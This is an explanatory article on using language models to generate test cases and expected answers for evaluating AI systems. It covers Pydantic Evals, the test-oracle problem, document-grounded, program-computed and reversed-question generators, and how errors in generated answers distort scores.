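# Using a language model to write test cases for evaluating AI systems, and how far its expected answers can be trusted

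## What is a test case for an AI system, and what is its expected output for?

A test case for an AI system is an input to give the system and, usually, the output that a correct system would return. A developer runs the system on a set of cases, called a dataset, and scores its outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that these tests reveal problems before they affect users. Programmers have long done the same with ordinary software, rerunning a suite of small tests after each change.

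Writing test cases by hand is slow, so developers often use a large language model (LLM), called the generator, to write them. The generator usually writes both the question and the expected answer. While the question only has to be useful, the score depends on the answer being correct, and an LLM can get it wrong.

### The parts of a case

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support assistant that runs on a language model, and the shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days after purchase. A case about the refund deadline could look like this:

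| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | "I bought headphones on 3 March. What is the last day I can ask for a refund?" |
| Expected output | "2 April" |
| Metadata | topic: refunds; difficulty: easy |
| Evaluator | exact match |

The assistant receives only the input. The evaluator, a scoring rule or program, then compares the assistant's reply with the expected output. Metadata mostly helps the developer sort the results and find out, for example, that the assistant handles shipping questions well and refund questions badly.

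These names come from Pydantic Evals, a Python library for testing AI systems, and Pydantic's *Core Concepts* defines them much as above. Other tools have the same parts under different names. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, the expected output is called the "target". According to UK AISI's *Datasets*, the target can be either a literal answer or guidance for a grading model.

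Both tools require only the input. In Pydantic Evals, evaluators that need an expected output skip any case without one. A developer with 200 good questions and no answers therefore gets no exact-match score, which is probably a large part of the reason developers are tempted to let a generator fill in the expected outputs.

### Three ways of scoring

Exact match, the simplest evaluator, passes only the reply "2 April". It fails "You can ask until 2 April", which is just as correct. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the expected text would pass that reply, but it would also pass the wrong answer "Not 2 April, I'm afraid". Exact rules are fast, free and repeatable, and they suit outputs with a fixed form, such as a category or a number.

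Word-overlap measures can score longer answers, but they sometimes rate a wrong answer above a correct one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives the example of a question about the Apollo 11 mission. A reply that copies the wording of the expected output but puts the landing on Mars would score higher than a correct reply in different words.

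An LLM judge avoids the wording problem. The judge is a second language model that receives the system's output and a rubric, a written description of what a good answer looks like. The developer can also show it the expected output. Datadog's *Pydantic Evaluations* has an example rubric that accepts a reply if it gives "the same answer as expected, possibly with explanation". Under that rubric, both correct replies about the refund should pass. However, the judge requires a model call for every case, and its verdicts can change from run to run. Rudd and colleagues also list several biases, including a tendency to favour long answers.

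Other checks need no expected output. Pydantic can check whether the output has the right data type and whether the system answered within a time limit. An LLM judge can also work without an expected output. For example, a developer might ask it to rate the coherence of an explanation of how black holes form on a scale of one to five.

The difference matters when the expected output is wrong. Suppose a generator wrote the refund case without being given the shop's policy, filled in a two-week limit, and stored "17 March" as the expected output. The table shows how a judge that follows its rubric exactly would grade three possible replies.

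| Assistant's reply | Exact match, "2 April" stored | Judge, "2 April" stored | Exact match, "17 March" stored | Judge, "17 March" stored | Check that the reply is text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 April" (right) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| "You can ask until 2 April" (right) | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| "17 March" (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |

When the case contains the wrong date, exact match and the judge both fail the correct replies and pass the incorrect one. The judge is more flexible than exact match only about phrasing. A real judge might sometimes flag a wrong expected output, but it has no way to check one shop's refund policy. The check for text gives the same verdicts whatever the case contains, and is almost no use for measuring how well the assistant handles refunds.

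A test case with no expected output can still depend on a correct answer. Pydantic's *Overview* of evaluators has its own refund case, which leaves the expected output blank. Its rubric for the judge requires the reply to acknowledge the request with empathy, ask for the reason, mention "our 30-day refund policy", and not process the refund at once, because a manager has to approve it. The 30 days and the manager's approval are facts about the business. If a generator invented them, the judge would grade replies against invented requirements. Similarly, the documentation of the software company Solace describes two evaluators that need no expected response, but one needs an expected path through a workflow and the other needs a list of expected facts. It is therefore useful to check every field of a test case for claims about the right answer, whichever evaluator is used.

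Storing an expected output lets every test run reuse an answer that someone worked out once. Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring and testing LLM applications, gives the example of software that extracts values from invoices. A judge model can compare each extracted value with the document, but this requires a model call per invoice, and the verdicts may vary. Alternatively, someone can label each test invoice once with its correct values, after which a plain text comparison checks the software's output instantly. Any mistake in those labels is repeated in every later run.

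### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models. They call whatever they use to tell correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. DevelopSense quotes a later definition by Howden, in which an oracle may be a table, values worked out by hand, simulation results, or an informal description of what the program should do. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a way to know the right output for a given input.

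The expected output is easy to find for some programs. If a program squares numbers, the tester can work it out by multiplying. A formal specification, where one exists, can also supply it. But Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, that most testing in industry has no such source, and a person has to check the behaviour by hand.

Their survey also makes the notion exact. An oracle $D$ takes a test run $a$, meaning an input together with the behaviour that followed, and returns true if it accepts the run and false if it rejects it. (It may give no verdict on some runs.) Beside it they set the ground truth $G$, an imaginary oracle that covers every run and always gives the right answer. Then:

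- $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$: whatever it accepts really is correct.
- $D$ is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$: it accepts everything that is correct.

On the refund question, exact match with "2 April" stored is sound but incomplete, since it never passes a wrong reply but rejects the correct full sentence. The check for text is complete but far from sound. Exact match with "17 March" stored is neither sound nor complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two resulting errors a miss, when the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm, when the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly.

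Even a carefully designed test can raise a false alarm. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers had not allowed for a better answer than the one they had in mind.

As Barr and colleagues admit, nobody can know $G$ except in trivial cases, and there may be more than one. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls a single true oracle for a software system "an unreasonable assumption", because engineers and users may differ on what counts as correct behaviour. In the refund case, the deadline is 1 April if the day of purchase counts as the first of the 30 days. If the 30 days start on delivery, nobody can work out the deadline without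 looking up the order. Two employees of the shop could disagree in good faith about which rule applies, and a case that stores "2 April" assumes that the 30 days start the day after purchase.

### Generated inputs and generated answers

*Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) explains that a test needs an input and an oracle to judge the result. Researchers automated the creation of inputs much sooner than that of oracles. Barr and colleagues reviewed nearly four decades of work on generating inputs and found many significant advances, none of which addressed how to check the behaviour that the inputs produced.

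*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes testing software that applies medical rules to data. Tools can generate random test inputs for this software, but it is unclear whether a rule should pass, fail, give a warning or not apply for a given input. One of the paper's suggestions is to ask an LLM whether the result is correct, since LLMs have probably been trained on the relevant medical knowledge and regulations.

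A generator that writes whole cases applies this remedy by default, usually without anyone having decided on it. It is very good at writing the inputs. For example, it can produce refund questions from people who lost the receipt, bought on 29 February, or write in broken English. Generated inputs can be too easy, too alike, or unlike anything a customer would type, but a developer can notice these faults by reading the inputs, without knowing the right answers. A poor input mostly wastes a place in the dataset or makes it less balanced.

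An expected output of "2 April" is a fact about the shop if an employee looked up the policy and counted the days, but it is only one model's answer if a generator wrote it. If the system under test gives a different answer from the generator's, the developer learns only that two models disagree. The developer also can't tell from the case alone that an expected output is wrong, because "17 March" looks as authoritative as "2 April".

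A generated answer can still be useful, because the generator may be a much stronger model than the system under test and can be given the company's documents. A strong model will add 30 days to 3 March correctly, but it can't work out by reasoning that the number of days is 30. General ability can't supply a private fact that is missing from the prompt, and the tests that developers most need for their own products tend to depend on many private facts.

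A developer can sometimes choose an input whose correct answer is already known, though most questions from customers don't come with a known answer. To measure how often a model makes things up, Rudd and colleagues suggest asking about things that do not exist, such as a security flaw with a catalogue number from the year 2037. The tester invented the number, so they know the correct reply is that there is no such entry.

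Expected outputs need checking even before anyone has measured how often generators get them wrong. Rudd and colleagues apply the same distinction to a case's extra fields. Descriptive tags are used to track how varied the dataset is. A list of terms or steps that the reply must contain needs auditing for correctness, because an error there can directly affect the score.

### Why developers generate cases anyway

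Developers often have little to test with except cases written for the purpose. A product that has not launched has no record of real users' questions, and testing is meant to find faults before users do. Public benchmarks are available from the first day, but none contains this shop's refund policy. Rudd and colleagues note that these benchmarks often lack the specifics of a given use, and that models may have been trained on them.

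Once a system has users, privacy constraints limit how their messages can be used, and their feedback leans towards complaints. Rare situations may take months to appear in the logs, or never appear, whereas a language model can write twenty examples of them on request.

Then there is cost. Rudd and colleagues give the standard estimate for the number of cases a test needs:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,\hat m(1-\hat m)}{\epsilon^2}$$

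Here $\hat m$ is the score the developer expects, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error, and $z$ is a constant set by the desired confidence, 1.96 for 95%. A system expected to score about 80% needs roughly 246 cases for a margin of five percentage points, and about 1,537 for a margin of two. If the developer wants separate scores for refunds, shipping and complaints, each topic needs its own few hundred cases. Having experts write that many is expensive, but a language model can easily generate them. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which cases are drawn, and treats every expected output as correct. Adding cases does not make a dataset more accurate if the proportion of wrong expected outputs stays the same.

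Rudd and colleagues call human-annotated datasets "golden" and generated ones "silver". They advise starting from benchmark items or human-annotated examples, generating more from those to get a rough sense of direction, and gradually improving the silver dataset until it becomes golden. Improving the inputs mostly means removing some and adding others, but improving the expected outputs requires someone to find the right answers, which is the work that generating the cases was supposed to avoid.

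## How does a generator turn data types and instructions into test cases?

To run test cases automatically, a program needs them all in the same form. A developer can ask a chatbot for questions and answers and paste them into a file, but tools built for the job ask the model for structured data. The Python library Pydantic Evals does this with a function called `generate_dataset`, whose source code is public. The function sends one request to a language model and checks the form of the response, but not whether the answers are right.

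### From data types to a schema

The developer starts by declaring three data types, for the input, the expected output and the metadata. Each type lists its fields and what they may contain. The example in Pydantic's *Dataset Management*, which generates questions about world capitals and landmarks, declares these:

| Type | Field | Allowed content | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | question | text | a question to answer |
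| Input | context | text or nothing | optional context |
| Expected output | answer | text | the answer |
| Expected output | confidence | number from 0 to 1 | confidence level |
| Metadata | difficulty | text | easy, medium or hard |
| Metadata | category | text | question category |

The library converts the types into a JSON schema. JSON is a plain-text format for structured data, and a schema is a formal description of the fields an object must have, with the type and range of each. The part for the expected output looks roughly like this:

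```json
"AnswerOutput": {
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "string", "description": "The answer to the question"},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["answer", "confidence"]
}
```

The full schema covers more than the three types. Pydantic's code for building it also gives each case an optional name and a list of evaluators, and lets the dataset have evaluators that apply to every case. The schema lists each built-in evaluator by name, with the arguments it takes, so the model can choose the marking rule as well as the question and the answer. It can even choose an LLM judge and write the rubric. Developers can add their own evaluators to the list, but the function has no argument for removing the built-in ones.

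Letting the model choose how to mark each case is useful because different answers suit different checks, such as exact match for a date or a rubric for an apology. Pydantic recommends evaluators specific to each case where they are appropriate. However, if the model misunderstands the task, the same misunderstanding can shape the question, the answer and the marking rule, so that the case still looks consistent. The library also used to include an evaluator called Python, which ran code stored in the dataset. According to Pydantic's *Upgrade Guide*, the project removed it in 2025 for security reasons.

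### One request, one response

The request consists of a system prompt and a user message. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model, contains the whole schema as text, the number of cases to write (three by default), and an instruction to return only the JSON object. The user message contains the developer's own instructions. In the capitals example, the developer asks for question-answer pairs about capitals and landmarks, both easy and challenging.

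The instructions are optional. Without them, the user message is only "Please generate the object", and the model's only guidance is the names and descriptions of the fields. If a developer were testing a refund assistant and the fields were called "question" and "answer", the model would probably write general-knowledge questions. The function doesn't supply any documents, search results or real customer messages, so the instructions or field descriptions must include any information about the shop that the model needs.

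The model returns all the cases in a single response, which helps it avoid repeating questions it has already written. The schema lists the fields in the order name, input, metadata, expected output, evaluators. A model that follows this order gives a question a label such as "hard" before it writes the answer. The response must be bare JSON, so the model can't work through the problem there first, although many current models can reason before they respond.

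The function then removes any Markdown code fences around the response, parses it as JSON, and validates it against the declared types. If the response doesn't fit, the function prints it and raises an error without asking the model to try again. The code allows one retry of the model call, but the call has already finished when parsing begins.

According to a comment in the source code, the developers plan to pass the schema through the library's structured-output feature instead of pasting it into the prompt, once they have fixed a bug elsewhere. This would probably reduce the number of badly formed responses, but it would not make the answers more accurate.

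If validation succeeds, the developer can save the dataset as a YAML or JSON file. The library writes the schema to a second file alongside it, so that a code editor can complete field names and flag invalid entries during manual editing. An editor that uses the schema will flag a confidence of 1.5, but not a wrong answer such as "Lyon" in place of "Paris".

The dataset has no standard field for the model that wrote it or the instructions the model received. Developers who want to know this later have to record it themselves, for example in the metadata.

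### What validation can and cannot catch

The table shows what would happen to various faults in the capitals dataset.

| Fault in the generated text | Result |
|---|---|
| A case has no question | error |
| A confidence is 1.2 | error |
| A case has an undeclared field called "source" | error |
| A case uses an evaluator that does not exist | error |
| Two cases have the same name | error |
| The capital of France is "Lyon" | accepted |
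| A difficulty is "quite hard" | accepted |
| A question is about football | accepted |
| The same question appears twice under different names | accepted |
| The developer asked for ten cases and got seven | accepted |
| A case has no expected output | accepted |

Validation guarantees that the required fields are present and that their values have the right types and fall within any declared ranges. It can't check whether an answer is true, whether a question is relevant to the product, or whether the questions differ enough from one another.

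A few of the accepted faults are easy to prevent. In the example, difficulty is a free-text field, and the words "easy, medium, hard" appear only in its description, which the model may not follow. If the developer declares the field as a choice among those three words, any other value causes an error. A missing expected output is harder to prevent, because the schema makes that field optional whatever type the developer declares. Exact match skips any case without an expected output and leaves it out of the score without warning. A short loop over the cases can find these gaps and count the cases.

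The function also rejects the whole response if any case fails validation. If each case independently has a 1% chance of a formatting fault, a batch of three passes 97% of the time, but a batch of fifty passes only about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). A developer can sometimes repair the printed response by hand, but smaller batches are less trouble.

### The landmark on the Seine

Pydantic's page prints two cases as sample output for the capitals example. Both pass validation.

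| Part | One case | The other case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of France? | Which world-famous landmark is located on the banks of the Seine River? |
| Expected answer | Paris | Eiffel Tower |
| Expected confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Difficulty | easy | hard |
| Category | Geography | Landmarks |
| Evaluator | EqualsExpected | EqualsExpected |

The Eiffel Tower stands by the Seine, but so does the Louvre, and most people would also accept Notre-Dame, which is on an island in the river. The stored answer is right, but the test case treats it as the only right answer.

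The evaluator makes this worse. In the source code that Pydantic publishes, EqualsExpected tests whether the system's output equals the expected output, and it compares the two objects as wholes. Here the object contains the confidence as well as the answer, so both have to match. The results for some possible replies would be:

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.9 | pass |
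| Eiffel Tower | 0.95 | fail |
| The Eiffel Tower | 0.9 | fail |
| Louvre | 0.9 | fail |
| Notre-Dame | 0.9 | fail |
| Big Ben | 0.9 | fail |

A system that names the right landmark with slightly more confidence fails, just as one that answers "Big Ben" does. This check is sound, because it never passes a wrong answer, but it is very incomplete, because it fails right answers whose confidence differs at all from the expected value. In the easy case, the question about France, a system that answers "Paris" with a confidence of 1.0 also fails.

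The confidence is the system's report about its own answer, so it has no correct value, and the generator had no basis for choosing 0.9 rather than 0.93. A developer can test confidence by checking over many cases whether the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 0.9, which doesn't require an expected confidence in each case.

The "hard" label is doubtful too, as the Eiffel Tower is probably the first landmark most people would name. The instructions asked for both easy and challenging questions and the developer requested two cases, so the model may simply have labelled one case easy and the other hard. No step measured difficulty. The categories also overlap, since a question about a landmark is a geography question.

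Pydantic recommends EqualsExpected for structured data and classification. The output in this example is structured, but one of its fields is free text and the other is a number nobody could predict, so the recommendation doesn't fit well.

The documentation includes these two cases to show what the function produces, and they are far too few to estimate an error rate. A developer who ran them would notice the problem at once, because a system that knows geography would probably score zero. But if only one question in ten had several right answers, the same system might score around 90%, and the developer could easily mistake that for its real performance.

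### Repairing the case

The Seine question is easier to fix by narrowing it than by storing every acceptable answer. "Which iron tower on the bank of the Seine in Paris opened in 1889?" has only one answer. A list of acceptable answers to the original question has no obvious end. It might include the Musée d'Orsay, and someone from Rouen could fairly argue for a landmark there.

The types, the instructions and the evaluator all need changes so that the generator is more likely to write questions like that, and so that the test marks the replies sensibly. Here is one version, without the import lines:

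```python
class QuestionInputs(BaseModel, use_attribute_docstrings=True):
    question: str
    """A question that exactly one place can answer"""

class CaseInfo(BaseModel, use_attribute_docstrings=True):
    category: Literal['capital', 'landmark']
    other_names: list[str]
    """Other names for the correct place, never a different place"""

def plain(name: str) -> str:
    return name.strip(' .').lower().removeprefix('the ')

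@dataclass
class SamePlace(Evaluator[QuestionInputs, str, CaseInfo]):
    def evaluate(self, ctx: EvaluatorContext[QuestionInputs, str, CaseInfo]) -> bool:
        accepted = [ctx.expected_output, *ctx.metadata.other_names]
        return plain(ctx.output) in [plain(name) for name in accepted]

async def main():
    dataset = await generate_dataset(
        dataset_type=Dataset[QuestionInputs, str, CaseInfo],
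        n_examples=10,
        extra_instructions="""
        Write questions about capitals and landmarks around the world.
        Add a date, a material or a purpose until only one place fits.
        Expected output: the usual English name and nothing else.
        """,
    )
    for case in dataset.cases:
        assert case.expected_output and case.metadata, case.name
        case.evaluators = []
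    dataset.evaluators = [SamePlace()]
    dataset.to_file('places.yaml', custom_evaluator_types=[SamePlace])
```

The expected output is now just a name. If the system under test also returns a confidence, the developer can leave it out of the comparison. *pydantic-evals 2.74.0* (Colvin, Trylesinski and colleagues, 2026) runs the system through a small wrapper function that the developer writes, and this function can return only the answer.

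The test cases no longer include a difficulty label. The developer can judge difficulty better from which questions several systems fail than from the generator's guess. The category must now be one of two fixed words.

The loop near the end stops the program if a case lacks an expected output or metadata. It also discards the evaluators the model chose, and the next line replaces them with the developer's own rule. Deleting the model's evaluators is more reliable than asking it to leave them out.

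With "Eiffel Tower" as the expected output and "Tour Eiffel" among the other names, the new rule passes "The Eiffel Tower", "eiffel tower" and "Tour Eiffel". It now marks "Louvre" as wrong. It also fails "It's the Eiffel Tower", which is reasonable if the system should return only a name. For a system that answers in sentences, the developer could use an LLM judge or give partial credit. An example evaluator from Colvin and colleagues gives 1.0 for an exact match and 0.8 for a reply that merely contains the expected text.

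A smaller fix would solve only the confidence problem. The built-in Contains evaluator can check the answer field and ignore the rest of the object. However, it takes the text to look for as a separate argument, so the case would store the answer in two places, and a reviewer who corrected one could easily miss the other.

None of these changes ensures that the generated facts are true. The model could still write the wrong year into a question or store the wrong tower as the answer. The list of other names also adds a new source of error, because the test would pass a wrong reply if the list included a different landmark.

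### Ways to steer the generator

The main thing a developer can add is information. For the shop's refund assistant, the instructions should give the 30-day limit, explain how to count the days, and describe any exceptions, such as opened software or sale items.

Stricter types make the format of values more consistent. If the developer declares the refund deadline as a date instead of text, the generator has to write it in a standard date format. Differences in wording then can't break exact match, provided that the system under test also returns a date. A type can't express "a question that exactly one place can answer", so requirements like that belong in the field descriptions or the instructions.

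When an answer takes several steps, it can help to include a metadata field called "working". The metadata comes before the expected output in the schema, so the model can write "3 March plus 30 days is 2 April" before it gives the answer. A reviewer can also check a line of working faster than they can solve the problem from scratch. The working can still contain a mistake or start from the wrong policy.

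The function has no argument for example cases, but the developer can paste some into the instructions. Two or three good hand-written cases show the expected length, tone and format more clearly than a description does. But models tend to imitate examples closely, so if every example is about headphones, many of the generated cases will be too.

In a large batch, the model can see the cases it has already written, but a single fault ruins the whole batch, and a very long response may hit the model's length limit and be cut off. Separate small batches avoid both problems, but the model can't see the cases from other calls, so ten calls with identical instructions could easily produce ten questions about the capital of France.

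Varying the instructions from one call to the next reduces the repetition. For the refund assistant, the developer could write down:

- four topics: the refund deadline, a damaged item, a lost receipt, an exchange
- four kinds of customer: a first-time buyer, an angry regular, someone who writes in broken English, a company with an account
- two kinds of message: a single line, a long story with the question at the end

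These give $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ combinations, and three cases for each make 96. A few combinations may make little sense, and the developer can drop them. The developer now decides the mix, and can ask for more cases on common topics and fewer on rare ones. The topic label also becomes more reliable, because the program can copy it from the list instead of leaving it to the model. The library rejects a dataset in which two cases have the same name, and several calls may each produce an "Angry Customer Refund", so a program that merges the batches should rename the cases.

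The developer can also choose which model to use. According to Pydantic's documentation, the current version of the function takes the same arguments as the older one but has a newer default model. With any model, the instructions still have to include the shop's policy.

Finally, a developer can use the function only to generate questions, then delete the expected outputs and have someone who knows the policy write the answers.

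### Generators that start from something else

Other tools start from material the developer already has. GitLab's *Synthetic Prompt Eval Dataset Generator Feedback* describes an internal tool that uses Claude to write datasets for testing prompts. The developer gives it the ID and version of a prompt already in the product, and a name for the new dataset. GitLab presents the result as a starting point for more refined testing later.

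Starting from the prompt saves the developer from describing the task again, and it should keep the questions close to what the product does. But the dataset can repeat the prompt's mistakes. If the refund assistant's prompt gives the limit as 14 days when the real policy is 30, the generated cases will probably expect 14 days too, and the assistant will pass them.

LatticeFlow's *Dataset Generation* describes a pipeline in which a data source supplies rows of input and a series of steps called synthesizers turns each row into a finished test case. The pipeline can generate questions and answers from a folder of documents, so a reviewer can check the expected outputs against those documents. It can also write red-teaming prompts, which are inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour from a particular application.

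LatticeFlow's pipeline can also add reference answers to questions the developer already has. This suits a team with plenty of real customer messages but no labels. The inputs then come from real customers, but the model writes every expected output.

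## How can the expected output be tied to a source, a program or a real record?

A language model that writes expected answers from memory can be wrong about any subject, especially one company's private rules. Several designs instead take the answer from a document, a running program, a value chosen in advance, or a record of what people did. A developer can also store no answer and check only whether the reply meets certain conditions. In most of these designs a language model still writes the question, and many of the remaining errors are mismatches between the question and the answer.

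### Answers drawn from documents

*YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that writes questions and answers from any collection of documents, such as a shop's policies. It works in six steps:

1. The tool converts PDFs, Word files and web pages to plain text, and a vision model adds descriptions of the images.
2. It splits each document into chunks, starting a new one when the topic changes or the current chunk gets too long. To detect a change of topic, it turns each sentence into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and compares neighbouring sentences. It also joins some randomly chosen chunks, so that some questions draw on several parts of a document.
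3. A language model writes a short summary of the whole document.
4. Several models each receive the summary and a chunk, and write questions with answers. For every answer, they must copy out the exact passages that support it.
5. The tool discards questions whose quotes don't match the chunk closely enough.
6. It groups questions that are nearly identical and keeps one from each group.

The chunk keeps the models focused on details, and the summary supplies context that the chunk may lack, for example when it contains only a table. Using several models makes the questions more varied.

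Step 5 relies on a grounding score, which is the average match between the quotes and the chunk:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{s}\ \frac{2\,L(c_i,s)}{|c_i|+|s|}$$

Here $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the quotes, $s$ is any passage in the chunk, $L$ is the number of characters that the quote and the passage share in the same order, and the bars stand for length. An exact copy scores 1, and the tool keeps questions that score above 0.85.

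This tolerance allows small differences in spacing or punctuation, but also more serious ones. Suppose the policy says "Customers may return any item within 30 days of purchase." and a model quotes it with "14 days". The sentences match in 55 of 57 characters, so the misquote scores 0.96 and passes. The tool also averages the scores of all the quotes, so a fabricated quote can pass if the others are exact.

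A bigger gap is that the score can't measure whether the quote supports the answer, because the right-hand side of the formula includes neither the question nor the answer.

In one of the project's own examples, the source was a news article about a hearing on a bill to loosen staffing rules for day-care centres in Idaho. A man told the committee how his 11-week-old nephew had died at a day care, and the committee then passed the bill five to four. The generator wrote a question about how the death had influenced the testimony, and answered that it moved the committee members and "played a significant role in bolstering the opposition". The supporting quote, the man's account of the death, matches the article almost perfectly. But the article reports no such effect on the committee or the opposition, and a human reviewer marked the case invalid.

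A correct answer can also come with the wrong quote. In another case, the generator correctly answered that a woman had four children, but quoted the sentence after the one that supports this, which doesn't mention the children. Anyone who checked the answer against the quote alone would have rejected it.

Quotes are most useful when they contain the whole answer, because a reviewer can then check the case in seconds. For a question about when the US Senate would take up procedural motions on five nominations, the generator quoted one sentence with the date, the names and the posts.

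The order of the fields may contribute to the bad quotes. In the prompt for questions that span several chunks, the citations come last, so a model that follows the order writes its answer first and then looks for support. Putting the quotes first would probably help. A developer could also give a second model only the question and the quotes, and keep the case if that model reaches the same answer.

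Neither change would help when the chunk omits something important. Page 1 of the shop's policy might allow returns within 30 days, while page 9 excludes opened headphones. A generator that sees only page 1 will give a 30-day deadline for returning opened headphones, with an exact quote that seems to support it. A summary of a few sentences is unlikely to mention the exception, and the randomly joined chunks will include both pages only by chance. The document may also be out of date.

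Removing near-duplicates can also magnify mistakes. The tool weights each remaining question by the size of its group, so that popular topics still count for more. If five models generate nearly the same question and the tool keeps a version with a wrong answer, the mistake counts five times. The tool doesn't compare the answers within a group, although disagreement among them would be a useful warning.

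A wrong expected answer that passes these checks will probably affect the scores. The tool's suggested evaluator is a panel of LLM judges that compares the replies of two systems at a time. The judges can see the source text, but they are told to choose the reply closer to the expected output.

### Answers computed by running a program

If a program can compute the answer, no model has to work it out. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, used this to build 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. They worked backwards from the solution:

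1. A language model turned real code from GitHub into a short, self-contained solution, and wrote inputs to test it with.
2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, ran the solution on those inputs. Whatever the solution returned became the expected output.
3. The model wrote the problem statement last, with the solution and the tests in front of it.

For 14 of the languages, the researchers mostly translated problems written for other languages instead.

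This method rules out slips in calculation, because each expected output is exactly what the reference solution returns. Whether it is correct depends on the solution and on the wording of the problem. Consider this function:

```python
def last_refund_day(bought: date) -> date:
    return bought + timedelta(days=29)
```

For a purchase on 3 March, the program returns 1 April, but running it in the sandbox doesn't show whether that date is right. It is correct if the problem statement counts the day of purchase as the first of the 30 days. If the statement says "30 days after purchase", the answer should be 2 April, and the test will fail every correct program.

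Writing the statement last reduces this risk because the model can describe what the code does. However, a model that sees the name `last_refund_day` may instead describe what the code seems meant to do.

Human annotators judged 87.6% of the problems they checked to be valid, and the most common fault was an incomplete problem statement. Some tests used a function or class name that the statement never gave. Others required an unusual input to produce a particular message that no programmer could have guessed. These omissions remained even though Chou and colleagues had told the model to include all the names and formats, and had used a second model to look for mismatches. They noticed similar omissions in BigCodeBench, a manually annotated benchmark.

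One of their other filters may have increased the share of faulty problems. To make the benchmark harder, they removed any problem that a fairly weak model solved in ten attempts out of ten, which cut about a quarter of the Python problems. This filter almost never removes a problem whose tests reject correct programs. If 10% of the problems were faulty at the start, removing a quarter of the total, all of them sound, would raise the faulty share to about 13%. The later search for mismatches lowers the share again.

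*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also ran code, but used it to check a model's solutions against tests the same model had written. GPT-4o created new Python problems by varying and combining old ones. It then wrote a solution and a set of tests for each problem, and worked out the expected values in the tests itself. If a test failed, the model received the result and could revise the solution, the tests or both. After a few rounds, the pipeline kept only the problems whose solutions passed every test.

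When a test passes, the model's solution has produced the output that the model expected. AutoCodeBench has no equivalent check, because its expected outputs come from running the solution. A match can still be wrong, because the model can change a correct test to fit a wrong solution. If the model misunderstands the problem, the test and the solution will probably contain the same mistake.

Garg and colleagues found that in the rejected problems, the model had often written a correct solution but the wrong expected values. This happened with problems such as computing Delannoy numbers, which count certain paths across a grid. Running the solution would have given the right values.

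They also found problem statements that didn't explain what to do in unusual cases, such as whether to return `None` or -1 for an empty list. They had the model reword each statement to cover what the tests required, and most of the systems they tested then scored 5–15% higher. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to the wording, not poor programming. But because the rewording makes the statement match the tests, a mistake in a test can become a stated requirement of the problem.

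Programs can compute answers for many tasks other than coding, such as totals on an invoice or the result of a database query. A person still has to check that the program follows the right rules.

### Answers chosen before the question

A developer can also set the answer first and then have a question written to fit it. The simplest way is to use a template such as "I bought {item} on {date}. What is the last day I can ask for a refund?" A program fills in the blanks and adds 30 days to the date to get the expected answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, that makes new versions of school maths problems in the same way, by replacing the numbers.

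Questions from one template all sound alike, so the developer may want a generator to reword them. But a reworded question may no longer match its expected answer. If the generator changes "3 March" to "early March", for example, the deadline of 2 April can no longer be worked out from the question.

The tester can set up a database instead of filling in a template. They might enter an order that arrived on 5 March into a test copy of the shop's system, then ask the assistant when the parcel came. If the assistant takes actions, the tester can specify what the database should contain afterwards, such as exactly one £40 refund for that order. The assistant may reach a better result that the tester didn't foresee, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the flight-booking loophole.

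The tester can also plant a fact by adding a made-up sentence to a long document, such as "The code for the warehouse door is 7316", and asking for the code. The answer is certain as long as no other sentence in the document gives a different code. But this mostly tests whether the system can find a sentence, which is easier than applying a policy.

Zhao and colleagues make new maths problems by turning old ones around. Their method hides one number in a problem, adds the original answer as a known fact, and asks for the hidden number. For example:

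| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop sells 12 pairs of headphones at $40 each. How much money does it take? | $480 |
| Reversed | A shop sells headphones at $40 a pair and takes $480. How many pairs does it sell? | 12 |

When a problem is reversed, the new answer is a number given in the original problem, so no model has to calculate it. But the reversed problem can have more than one correct answer. If a box holds 6 eggs, 20 eggs need 4 boxes, but so does any number of eggs from 19 to 24. A question asking how many eggs need 4 boxes therefore has six correct answers. The original answer must also be correct. If the headphones problem had wrongly given $470 as its answer, no whole number of headphones would solve the reversed problem.

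To catch such problems, a language model tries to solve each reversed question. It can also report that the question has no unique answer or that the text gives the answer away. The method accepts a question only if the model's solution matches the hidden number, and otherwise tries again. Zhao and colleagues used the same model, Gemini-3-Flash, to write and check the questions, so the model could misread a question the same way both times. The check also removes valid questions that are too hard for the model.

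A reversed problem may not test quite the same skill as the original. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B's score fell from 41.8% to 28.9% when the problems were reversed, while Gemma3-27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. The competition has few problems, so some of the change may be due to chance.

*ChartVerse* (2026) combines this approach with running code to make questions about charts. A script computes an answer from the code behind a chart, and a language model then writes a question to match the script. This avoids having a vision model read numbers off the picture. The question may still not match the script, for instance if it asks for the average when the script computed the median. As a check, the language model answers the question from the chart's code.

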